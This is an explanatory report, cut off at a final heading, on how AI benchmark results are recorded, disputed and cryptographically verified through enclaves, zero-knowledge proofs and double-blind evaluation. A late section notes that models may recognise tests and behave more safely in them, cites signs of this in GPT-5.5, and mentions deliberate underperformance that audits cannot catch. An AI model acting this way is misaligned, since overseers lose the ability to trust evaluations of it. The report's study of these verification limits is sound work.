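| Evaluation results | The score, its uncertainty, its scale and whether higher is better | A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test but poor on a coding test |
| Instance-level data (optional) | The prompt, output and score for each item, in a companion file | Outsiders can regrade the answers |

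Each file gets a random identifier, so a second run of the same test can't overwrite the first. The group can check the file on its own computer before submitting it as a pull request (a proposed change that others can review) to Hugging Face, the company that hosts the repository. Software checks the format, looks for missing files and warns about likely duplicates. If a maintainer approves the submission, the record becomes public.

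None of these steps tests whether the score is true. An invented score in a correctly filled-in file would pass the automatic checks, so catching it would depend on a maintainer noticing that something was wrong.

Batzner and colleagues required few fields because a strict format would have excluded many existing results. As a result, the records contain little detail. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 27% of records name the service that ran the model and 23% give the temperature. That average weights every format equally, regardless of how many records it supplies. Across all records, the service is missing or unknown in over 98%, because a few large sources supply most of the data. alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, supplies 71% of it. Most records are therefore probably copies of published numbers, which a reader can trace to their source but can't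 recompute.

### Corrections, disputes and missing signatures

Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody is supposed to change its contents, since an edit could invalidate analyses that relied on it. To fix a small error such as a misspelt model name, a contributor submits a new record, and the old one stays in place with a note pointing to its replacement. If a record was a mistake or came from a faulty source, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a brief reason, but they don't delete it.

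Batzner and colleagues describe a hypothetical dispute over a score that a contributor copied from a leaderboard for AI agents. The agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness, and another contributor replies that the score was the official public figure at the time. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new result. They have the final say on contested decisions and would decide whether a record was clearly wrong, but not which of two methodologically valid runs was correct.

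These rules were still a proposal when the paper appeared in June 2026, because nobody had yet disputed a record. They seem sensible, but it is hard to know how volunteers would handle a dispute from a company that could lose customers over a low score.

The format has no field for a digital signature. A record can include a hash of its companion file, which would reveal a change made only to the item scores, but someone able to edit both files could update the hash too. IBM helped build the repository, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it. Without signatures, that assurance depends on the maintainers and on Hugging Face's version history.

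The version history makes hidden changes detectable. Hugging Face uses Git, which gives each saved version a hash that depends on the versions before it. If someone rewrote an old record and tried to hide the change, the later hashes would no longer match those in an earlier copy, but someone has to have kept that copy and compare the two to prove it. Official corrections also alter old files, because the maintainers add their notes to the record itself. A researcher who wants others to find exactly the same data should therefore cite the version as well as the record's identifier.

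### Two scores for LLaMA 65B

The best-known conflict in the repository concerns LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023. It has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Researchers at Hugging Face traced the gap to differences between the evaluation harnesses.

HELM, which gave 63.7, checked which letter the model produced as its answer. The version of lm-eval-harness that gave 48.8 compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each option. Suppose the right answer is B and the model would reply "B", but it assigns a higher probability to the text of option C. HELM would mark the question right and lm-eval-harness would mark it wrong, even though both programs were working correctly.

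Every Eval Ever accepts both scores as valid records. Each record lists the harness used, so a reader comparing the two can see a likely reason for the gap. If a third contributor submitted an MMLU score without naming the harness, the software would issue a warning but still accept the record, and researchers who needed that information could filter the record out.

Keeping both scores is the right decision, because deleting either would hide how much MMLU results depend on the method, but it leaves readers with more work. A company could truthfully advertise the 63.7, and only someone who looked up the model would find the 48.8. The harness field also identifies the software but not what it did differently, which Hugging Face's researchers had to work out.

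The choice of harness can matter even more for agents. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with one harness and 42.2% with another. Some results conflict only because they use different units. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text, and a paper that reports just "perplexity" could mean either.

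### What the item scores revealed

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether the format helps outsiders explain a failed reproduction. They reran three older open models on 14 HELM benchmarks, converted the official results and their own into the repository's format, and compared the scores item by item. They matched items by a hash of each question and its reference answer.

They could match items in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, which tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same product. Both runs had 1,000 items with the same numbering but no questions in common, because a newer version of a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its random sample. Anyone who matched the items by number would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions.

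Pythia-6.9B had official scores of zero on a reasoning test but got some answers right in the rerun. The official file contained only empty answers. Pythia had begun each reply with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, discarding the text before grading it. A reader who saw only the total would have attributed the zero to poor reasoning.

On a third test, WikiFact, about 92% of the scores agreed. HELM runs this test at a temperature that makes the answers partly random, so two runs can differ even if everything works. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on that item with probability

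p² + (1 − p)²

Two independent runs will agree 82% of the time on an item that the model gets right 90% of the time, and 50% of the time on an item it gets right half the time. Some disagreement is therefore normal, and requiring identical scores would fail an honest evaluator.

Few outsiders could afford to rerun every evaluation in the repository. Batzner and colleagues estimate that this would cost between $4,000 and $368,000, depending mainly on the model's price and whether an AI judge grades the answers. They assume 1,000 short questions per test, so even their highest figure is only $1.60 per test. Testing agents costs far more, and one run of Claude Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench Hard cost $412. Outsiders will depend more on somebody else's record when a test is expensive to rerun.

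### How well people document their results

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues used the repository to measure how much evaluators disclose. Their website, also called Evaluation Cards, combines the repository's results with facts about each model and benchmark descriptions that a language model drafts from published documentation. The software first matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The analysis covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Ghosh and colleagues didn't rerun any tests, so they could assess documentation and disagreement between scores, but not which scores are right.

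Their three main percentages have different denominators:

| Finding | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field | Combinations of a model, a benchmark or part of one, and a metric | 48,698 of 50,461 |
| 98.2% had a single reporting party | Pairs of a model and a benchmark | About 49,000 of 49,865 |
| 51.9% diverged beyond the 5% threshold | Metric groups with scores from several organisations | 94 of 181 |

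For most tests, the basic fields are the temperature and the token limit. Tests of agents also need the harness, the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. This is strong evidence that the public records are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the results can't be reproduced, since a paper may give the temperature in an appendix that the database doesn't include. Filling in both fields wouldn't guarantee a successful rerun, because the check doesn't cover the random seed or the hardware.

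Developers documented their results less completely than third parties did. In 180 cases where a developer and a third party had both tested a model on the same benchmark, third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and developers filled in none.

Ghosh and colleagues found diverging scores in only 7.2% of the about 900 model-benchmark pairs that had more than one reporting party. The 51.9% figure covers only the 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. Those groups can account for at most 181 of the 900 pairs. Most of the pairs apparently had no comparable scores, and the 7.2% figure counts them as if they agreed. The 51.9% is therefore the better guide to how often comparable reports conflict. But the 181 groups are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the database, so it would be wrong to conclude that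 half of all published scores are unreliable.

A group diverges if its highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale, or five points on a 0-to-100 scale. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of questions in a test, so chance alone may explain some of the divergence on small tests.

Errors in matching names may explain other conflicts. When Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind by hand, their software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly, but only 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. Merging two different benchmarks could create a false conflict, and splitting one benchmark in two could hide that two reports cover the same benchmark. In their largest example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact, another evaluator, reported 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to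 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different models.

The figure for benchmark documentation is less informative because it mostly reflects how many benchmarks the project had yet to describe. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of 28 descriptive fields filled in, but just 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the automatically drafted descriptions. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the fields filled in and the rest had 11%.

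### GPT-5 on MATH-500

Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. In their profile of GPT-5, Ghosh and colleagues give a range from 84.7%, reported by the website LLM Stats, to 98.9%, reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Elsewhere in the paper they attribute a score of 99.4% on the same test to Artificial Analysis, so that company may have published several results with different settings.

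Each of the 500 problems is worth 0.2 percentage points. If the graders gave no partial credit, a single run could not score 84.7% or 98.9%, the two ends of the range, so both scores must be averages over several runs or come from a different number of problems. MATH-500 is a selection from a larger test, and LLM Stats may have recorded a score on the larger test under the wrong name.

An outsider can see that the reports differ by 14 points but can't tell whether GPT-5 did worse in one test or somebody mislabelled a number. Item scores would probably settle this quickly. The settings might help too, but 202 of the 213 GPT-5 results in the database lack the temperature, the token limit or both.

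### Hugging Face's "verified" badge

Hugging Face launched its own system, Community Evals, in the same month as Every Eval Ever. Community Evals stores a model's scores in the model's repository, beside the weights, and displays them on the model's page and on a leaderboard for each benchmark. Only the benchmark, the task and the score are required, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*. Anyone can submit a score for any model through a pull request, and the model's page labels it as a community result while the request is open.

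The two systems differ most in how much power they give the model's developer. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that on Community Evals, the developer can close a pull request or hide a result. A critic who submits an unflattering score can argue in the discussion thread, but the developer controls the page. On Every Eval Ever, the developer can ask the maintainers to mark a record as disputed but can't remove it. Readers who suspect that a model's page is too flattering can look for missing scores in Every Eval Ever.

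The coalition has built a tool that copies results from Every Eval Ever to Community Evals, each with a link back to the full record. It covers four benchmarks so far. If the model's page already shows a different score, the tool reports a conflict and doesn't mark the new score as ready to post. This is a reasonable precaution against errors, but it makes the scores most likely to make readers reconsider harder to publish. Models without a page on Hugging Face, which include most commercial ones, can't receive scores this way.

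Hugging Face gives a score a "verified" badge if it comes with a valid token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI. This is close to an attestation, with Hugging Face as the witness. The badge makes it much harder to submit an invented score, but it doesn't show that the settings were fair, that the submitter reported every run, or that anyone reviewed the answers. The coalition's guide describes scores with this badge as "independently verified", which could mislead readers because the badge doesn't require an outsider to run the test.

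Evaluation Cards also has a "verified" checkmark, but it means something different. According to EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, a result qualifies if an organisation submits it through its official Hugging Face account. Like a signature, the checkmark is useful evidence of who made the claim, but readers have to trust Hugging Face's login system instead of checking a key themselves. A developer could earn the checkmark for its own score even if no one else had run the test.

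### Limits of a voluntary archive

Submission to Every Eval Ever is voluntary, so developers can leave out results they dislike. The database also reflects what people already find interesting. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested models. Only 0.8% of safety test results come solely from the model's developer, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. But these percentages cover only the results in the database, and nobody knows how many unfavourable ones evaluators withheld. Publishing a plan before each test would help. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but it is empty for every benchmark.

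Instance-level data are also optional, but they made the HELM investigation possible. To compare the difficulty of individual questions, Batzner and colleagues used three datasets with item scores, the largest of which had 350 items. Another public repository, OpenEval, organises all its data around individual test items, which suits this kind of research much better. The two approaches complement each other, because a format that required item scores would have to exclude most of the numbers people quote.

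The maintainers have become a modest central authority, since they decide which submissions to merge, which records to retract and which fields the format requires. They also have some interests of their own. The EvalEval Coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* lists the coalition's hosts as Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Hugging Face supplied 12% of the results, and EleutherAI develops lm-eval-harness, one of the two programs in the LLaMA conflict. The rules for Evaluation Cards require maintainers to declare such interests when they bear on a proposal.

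These maintainers have much less power than an auditor, because anyone who thinks the maintainers have treated a record unfairly can copy the whole database, restore the record and publish a rival version. Nobody can do that with an auditor's confidential files. Most readers will use the official site, though, so a rival version would struggle to get attention. The coalition also avoids claiming an auditor's role. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* describes a company's reported score as a claim, "not an audited fact", and adds that the site doesn't certify any model as safe.

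Contamination, which happens when models train on test questions, is harder to fix. The companion files make questions and reference answers easy to download. This does little extra harm when a benchmark is already public, but it could ruin a new one. Some evaluators therefore keep their prompts secret, in line with ISED's advice. Evaluation Cards records known contamination only as free text, which doesn't affect a benchmark's documentation score. Ghosh and colleagues plan to add a structured field.

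Evaluators currently can't supply item scores for a secret test without revealing its prompts, because the format for item data requires them. The repository could instead accept each item's score with a hash in place of the text. It already uses a hash of each question and its reference answer to match items across runs. Outsiders could then recompute the total and see where two reports disagreed, though they still couldn't judge whether an answer deserved its score.

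## Attestable Audits and proofs that a benchmark was run

Every Eval Ever can't confirm that a test took place, but *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that can. The test runs inside a secure enclave, whose hardware signs a record of the software it started, together with hashes of the model and the test. An outsider can check that record without seeing the model or the questions, but receives only one number as the result. The design therefore gives good evidence that the run happened but little help to anyone who wants to question the score. Zero-knowledge proofs can give similar evidence without special hardware, and they now need much less computation than they did in 2024.

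### How an enclave attests to its software

A secure enclave encrypts its memory to hide it from the machine's operator, and the hardware keeps its own record of the software that starts inside. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes this record as typically a hash chain. The hardware begins with a fixed value and updates it as each piece of software loads:

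new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece of software and the order in which the pieces loaded. Changing a single line of code would produce a different measurement.

Software inside the enclave can then request an attestation from the hardware. The attestation contains the measurement, any extra data that the software supplies (such as a model's hash), and a signature over both. The signing key never leaves the hardware, and the manufacturer vouches for the key.

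A remote recipient of the attestation compares its measurement with the published one for software they trust and checks its signature against the manufacturer's public key. Anyone can reproduce the published measurement by building the software from its public source code. If both checks pass, genuine hardware was running exactly that software. The list of trusted measurements has to stay current, because researchers may find a security flaw in a version that once looked safe.

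Enclaves also use attestation to receive secrets. Each time an enclave starts, it generates a new pair of encryption keys and puts the public key in its first attestation. A developer who has checked this attestation can encrypt a model with that key, knowing that only the software in the enclave can decrypt it and that the company running the server sees only the encrypted file.

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is any good. If the published code contained a scoring error, every genuine enclave would reproduce it and still sign a valid attestation.

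### From the original model to the user's answer

Attestable Audits has three protocols, the first of which prepares the model. Enclaves have limited memory, so a developer may need to quantise the model (store its weights with fewer bits). The developer sends the encrypted full model to an enclave, which quantises it, signs the hashes of both versions and returns the quantised model. Anyone can then confirm that the small model came from the large one.

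The second protocol runs the audit. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions, which the auditor has already agreed with a regulator. Neither has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with anything outside it. The test code produces one aggregate result, which the enclave publishes with an attestation.

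The third protocol shows a user that the model answering is the audited one. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations, loads the developer's model and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with its own attestation. If the answer exposes a fault that the audit missed, the user can give the attestation to a regulator as evidence.

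According to the paper's step-by-step listings, the enclave adds the following data to each signed measurement:

| Protocol | Data the enclave signs | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model | Hash of the full model; hash of the quantised model | The published software made the second model from the first |
| Running the audit | Hash of the quantised model; one hash covering the test code and questions | The published software loaded this model and this test |
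| Answering a user | Hash of the answering model; the prompt; the answer; the audit result | This model gave this answer to this prompt |

The audit result is missing from the second row. The paper's main text describes the audit attestation as covering the result, but in the listing the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. If a programmer followed the listing literally, anyone who passed the result along could change a score of 51 to 61, and the signature would still be valid. The third protocol would then copy the false score into every user's attestation. To fix this, the enclave only has to sign the result along with the hashes. The listing is a simplified sketch, so the prototype's code may already do this.

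Selective reporting is harder to prevent. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that block communication, so an operator who disliked a result could presumably stop it from leaving the machine and run the test again. The enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, but it contains only a key, so outsiders would know that the enclave had started but not which model or test was involved. Publishing hashes of the model and test before the run begins would make an abandoned run much easier to notice.

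Quantisation also leaves a gap, because a developer may audit the quantised model and serve the full one. The attestations show how the two models are related, but the score was measured on the quantised model, and the paper treats it as a valid approximation of the full model's score. The prototype gives some idea of how good that approximation is.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters, at 4-bit precision. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (whether a model gives toxic replies to users' messages). They compared this with the same 4-bit model running without an enclave, on four and on eight processor cores, and a 16-bit version running on a GPU, the type of chip that usually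 runs language models.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to the reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
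| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much per token as the same four cores without it (5.80 / 2.61) and about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure is 2.61 / 0.12, which compares the processor without the enclave to the GPU.

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the hourly price because the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large and the enclave could not use half of its cores. The rest of the gap with the GPU arises because this type of enclave runs models on ordinary processors.

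For short tests, the cost hardly matters. Five hundred summaries at the median length of 38 tokens total 19,000 tokens, which would cost about $1.10. Tests of AI agents can use far more tokens. Reaching AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens on a single cyber task would take the enclave about 16 days, compared with three and a half hours on the GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with enclave support could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Nvidia's H100 has this feature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers it the most relevant enclave technology for AI governance because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. The paper says enclaves might verify the result of a specific safety evaluation, but concludes that the technology needs more research before regulators could rely on it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting by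 the safety organisation FAR.AI, says that current enclaves are also typically impractical for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes.

The MMLU scores of the three 4-bit runs differ by no more than chance would explain, since a score from 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The GPU's score was 7.5 points above the enclave's, probably a real difference. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the lower precision and to a difference in context size (how much text the model can take in at once). A certificate for the 4-bit model would therefore have understated what the full model can do. If the test measured knowledge of chemistry or hacking, that could be dangerous if a regulator relied on the certificate to decide whether the full model was safe.

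### An attested run without open evidence

An outsider who checks the attestations can confirm that an agreed test ran on a model with a known hash. They can't regrade an answer, combine the item scores in another way or find out which questions the model got wrong, because the protocol publishes only one aggregate result.

The prototype's MMLU score depends on how unreadable replies are counted. It is 51.4% if they count as wrong and 57.4% if they are left out, which implies that the software couldn't read about 52 of the 500 replies. The lower figure suits a customer who needs a usable answer letter every time, and the higher one suits a researcher who wants to measure what the model knows. Schnabl and colleagues report both, but a developer who followed the protocol would publish whichever one the test code produced.

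A toxicity rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic replies out of 500. Readers can't tell whether those replies contained swearing or instructions for hurting someone. They also can't check the classifier that labelled the replies toxic.

Every Eval Ever has the opposite weakness, since readers can recompute some of its results but don't know whether the runs were real. The two approaches would work well together. The test code controls what leaves the enclave, so for a public benchmark the code could release all the outputs in a file, and the enclave could sign a hash of that file. For a secret test, the code could release each item's score with a hash of the question.

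The main reason to release less is confidentiality. A model's answer can reveal the question, and competitors can train their own models on the answers. Both concerns are much weaker for a public benchmark such as MMLU.

### Proving each answer mathematically

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses zkSNARKs instead of an enclave. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the person who made it.

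The developer first commits to the model by publishing H(W), a hash of its weights W. Software then translates the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints, one set for each operation that the model performs. For a test question x and an answer y, the developer produces a proof of this statement:

"I know weights W that have the hash H(W), and a model with these weights turns x into y."

The checker sees x, y, H(W) and the proof, but never W. A developer who invented an answer could not, in practice, produce a proof that passed. The method requires a set of public random numbers, which many people generate together. The proofs are secure as long as at least one of those people deletes their secret contribution.

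A user can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from a model with the same hash. South and colleagues are concerned that a company could report good safety scores for a model trained to be safe and then serve a version without that training, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. A proof made after the fact is slightly weaker evidence, because it shows that the developer has a model that could have given the answer, not that this model gave it at the time. Repeated random challenges would still make it hard to serve a different model for long.

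Developers can package the proofs in ways that differ greatly in openness. The simplest package contains one proof for each test item, with the model's output. Anyone can use it to recompute the accuracy or calculate something the developer never intended to measure. For example, an outsider could check whether a facial recognition system is much less accurate for women or for people with darker skin. Alternatively, the developer can produce an extra proof that reveals only the final accuracy and hides the outputs.

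In 2024 the method worked only on very small models. A proof took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 parameters that reads handwritten digits. For nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, a proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a 219-gigabyte file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. The method needs a separate proof for each token from a language model, so at nanoGPT's speed a test with 500 one-letter answers would take 16 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. The Llama model in the enclave prototype is about 32,000 times larger than nanoGPT.

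### Faster proofs by 2026

Proofs have since become practical for much larger models. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on ways to check a model's outputs, cites a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. That is close to nanoGPT's time, although Llama-2-7B is 28,000 times as large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system designed specifically for language models, took only 388 seconds to prove a whole inference on the same model.

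In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers from several universities released a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider would commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. As Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the prototype handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a rival system and compares it with FlashProve. The machines behind these figures differ, so the times show only roughly how far the field has come:

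| System | Model | What one proof checks | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Every generated token in a 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds |

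FlashProve's default suits multiple-choice tests, where a single token can be the whole answer. At its reported speed, a test with 1,000 short questions would take about two and a half hours on one GPU. An outsider could download the roughly 19 gigabytes of proofs and check them all in about six hours on a single processor thread. A university group could manage this, as could a journalist with some technical help. Long written answers would need Sable's approach or FlashProve's optional setting, which checks every token against a looser standard.

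These proofs still add a large overhead to running the model. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times ordinary GPU inference, and 94 times under the heaviest load. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The 2025 enclave prototype had an overhead of about 48 times on a slow processor, so the overhead of a mathematical proof, relative to ordinary GPU use, is now roughly what that enclave's was a year earlier. A GPU enclave with a fivefold overhead would add far less than either type of proof.

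Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Proving every item separately in a 1,000-question test would reach that number in 20 runs. Sable is therefore suitable for open-weight models, while a developer with secret weights would need something like FlashProve.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that systems such as FlashProve don't prove the computation the company actually runs. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, in which tiny rounding differences can change the next token. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so these systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and that FlashProve's version of its model differed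 from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

For benchmark scores, the objection is less serious than these figures suggest. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These differences are much smaller than the gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit models in the enclave experiment. The proven score is still the whole-number version's score, and a developer should say so unless it serves that version to customers.

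Song's own system checks randomly chosen parts of the real floating-point computation and allows for rounding. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass, though stricter settings are available that require more computation. Evaluators must currently choose between an exact proof about a slightly different model and an approximate check of the real one. An exact proof seems better for a published score, because the evaluator can report which version it tested. The approximate check seems better for catching a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model, because that would make far more than half of the computation wrong.

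### What a verified run leaves open

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties in verifying another country's model evaluations: testing the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and ensuring the evaluation is effective. Enclaves help with the first two. Zero-knowledge proofs can also establish which model produced an answer and keep its weights secret, but neither method makes the evaluation more effective.

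An enclave would have run every broken task in SWE-Bench Pro as written and signed the total score. South and colleagues acknowledge the same limit and add that a developer could train a model to do well on one benchmark, prove the score and serve the same model to everyone. Every check would pass, although the model might be poor at anything the benchmark didn't cover. Enclaves have an advantage here because they can keep the questions secret, which makes training for the test harder.

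A matching hash also doesn't show that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users. If a model has learned to recognise tests and act more safely in them, that habit is part of its weights, so the hash will match in both settings. Apollo found signs that GPT-5.5 often suspected a test, so this concern is realistic. Schnabl and colleagues mention deliberate underperformance by models as a problem for audits, but their design can't detect it. The attestations users receive could help a little, since they let a user prove that the audited model gave a harmful answer outside the test.

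The settings may differ as well. The prototype ran MMLU at a temperature of 0.25, with a short instruction telling the model that it was a knowledgeable assistant. The data signed for a user includes neither. A user might find them by reading the enclave's published code, but few would try.

An enclave's attestation also can't show that the enclave itself is secure. Researchers have published successful attacks on several commercial enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that enclaves usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which is a serious weakness when the developer under test owns the machine. Song objects that enclaves move trust from the AI provider to the chip manufacturer, its secret keys and its firmware. In the prototype, Amazon designed the enclave technology and operated the servers, so anyone who distrusted Amazon would gain little from the signature.

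Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on the one they trust. This makes results harder to fake, because a forger would have to break every enclave to fool everyone. But it makes the model and the test less secure, because breaking any one enclave would expose them. It therefore suits open-weight models and public questions best.

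With zero-knowledge proofs, readers don't have to trust a chip, but they still have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers verified the protocol using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, and someone still has to compare the formal statements by hand.

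For now, customers of the large cloud services can't use the protocol that links an answer to an audited model. Amazon and Google both rent out secure enclaves, but *Beyond Training* reports that neither company's main service for running AI models gives customers attested answers. Even if a developer published a perfect attested audit, someone using its model through one of these services would have to trust the provider's claim that the audited model was answering.

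## The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026, Google and four other organisations announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's commercial models. AVERI ran private prompts on the model inside a secure enclave designed to hide the prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The partners call this a double-blind evaluation. They published the method but no safety score. The Attestable Audits prototype, by contrast, ran an open-weight model on public benchmarks, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

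OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, supplied AVERI's prompts, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own test.

### Secret prompts and secret weights

An evaluator who tests a commercial model through its API sends every prompt to the developer, who may accidentally include the prompts in training data. The developer can promise not to log the prompts, but the evaluator cannot check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security devices in AI hardware, raises the worse possibility that a developer who knew the prompts could train its model to behave safely only on those tasks.

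The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, as anyone can with an open-weight model, but developers of the most advanced commercial models almost never allow this. In *Double Blind Evals*, the partners' joint technical paper, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received such a model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) reports that most outside evaluators still see only a model's inputs and outputs.

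### Why an enclave is not enough

An enclave normally protects a customer from the company that owns the computer, unless that company colludes with the chip manufacturer. Google and AVERI needed protection from each other while sharing one machine, which an enclave doesn't provide by itself. If Google's software inside the enclave had copied the prompts and sent them out, the hardware would still have signed a valid record of that software.

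The partners' solution starts from the millionaires' problem, a classic puzzle in cryptography in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short open-source program that takes both balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts the program in an enclave. Both have read the code, and both check the enclave's attestation to confirm that it is running that program, so neither has to trust the other when they send in their balances.

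In an AI evaluation, some of the code is secret too, because the developer's inference code, which runs the model, may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator grades. Each side therefore has to approve a program it can't fully read. *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* addresses the same problem for any secret program that processes someone else's data.

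Trask and colleagues get around this by restricting what the hidden code can do. A model's design may be secret, but its code consists largely of calls to public software libraries, for operations such as adding two tables of numbers. The developer can black out the sensitive lines, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those lines call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden lines calculate, but can be confident that they won't leak the prompts. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

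The list protects secrecy much better than it protects accuracy. A developer could hide a line that made its model more cautious during the test, since this would take only ordinary arithmetic, which the list permits. To rule this out, the evaluator could send harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. Trask and colleagues describe no such check, and they don't say whether the enclave included any safety filters that Google puts around the model for its customers.

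### The procedure step by step

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
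4. If the two sets of code must fit together closely, each party can upload a fake model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real files and its code, with any secret lines blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with evidence that the hidden lines call only permitted functions, and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

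The fake versions in step 4 let programmers find errors in their code before anyone uploads a real secret.

### What AVERI tested and who saw the results

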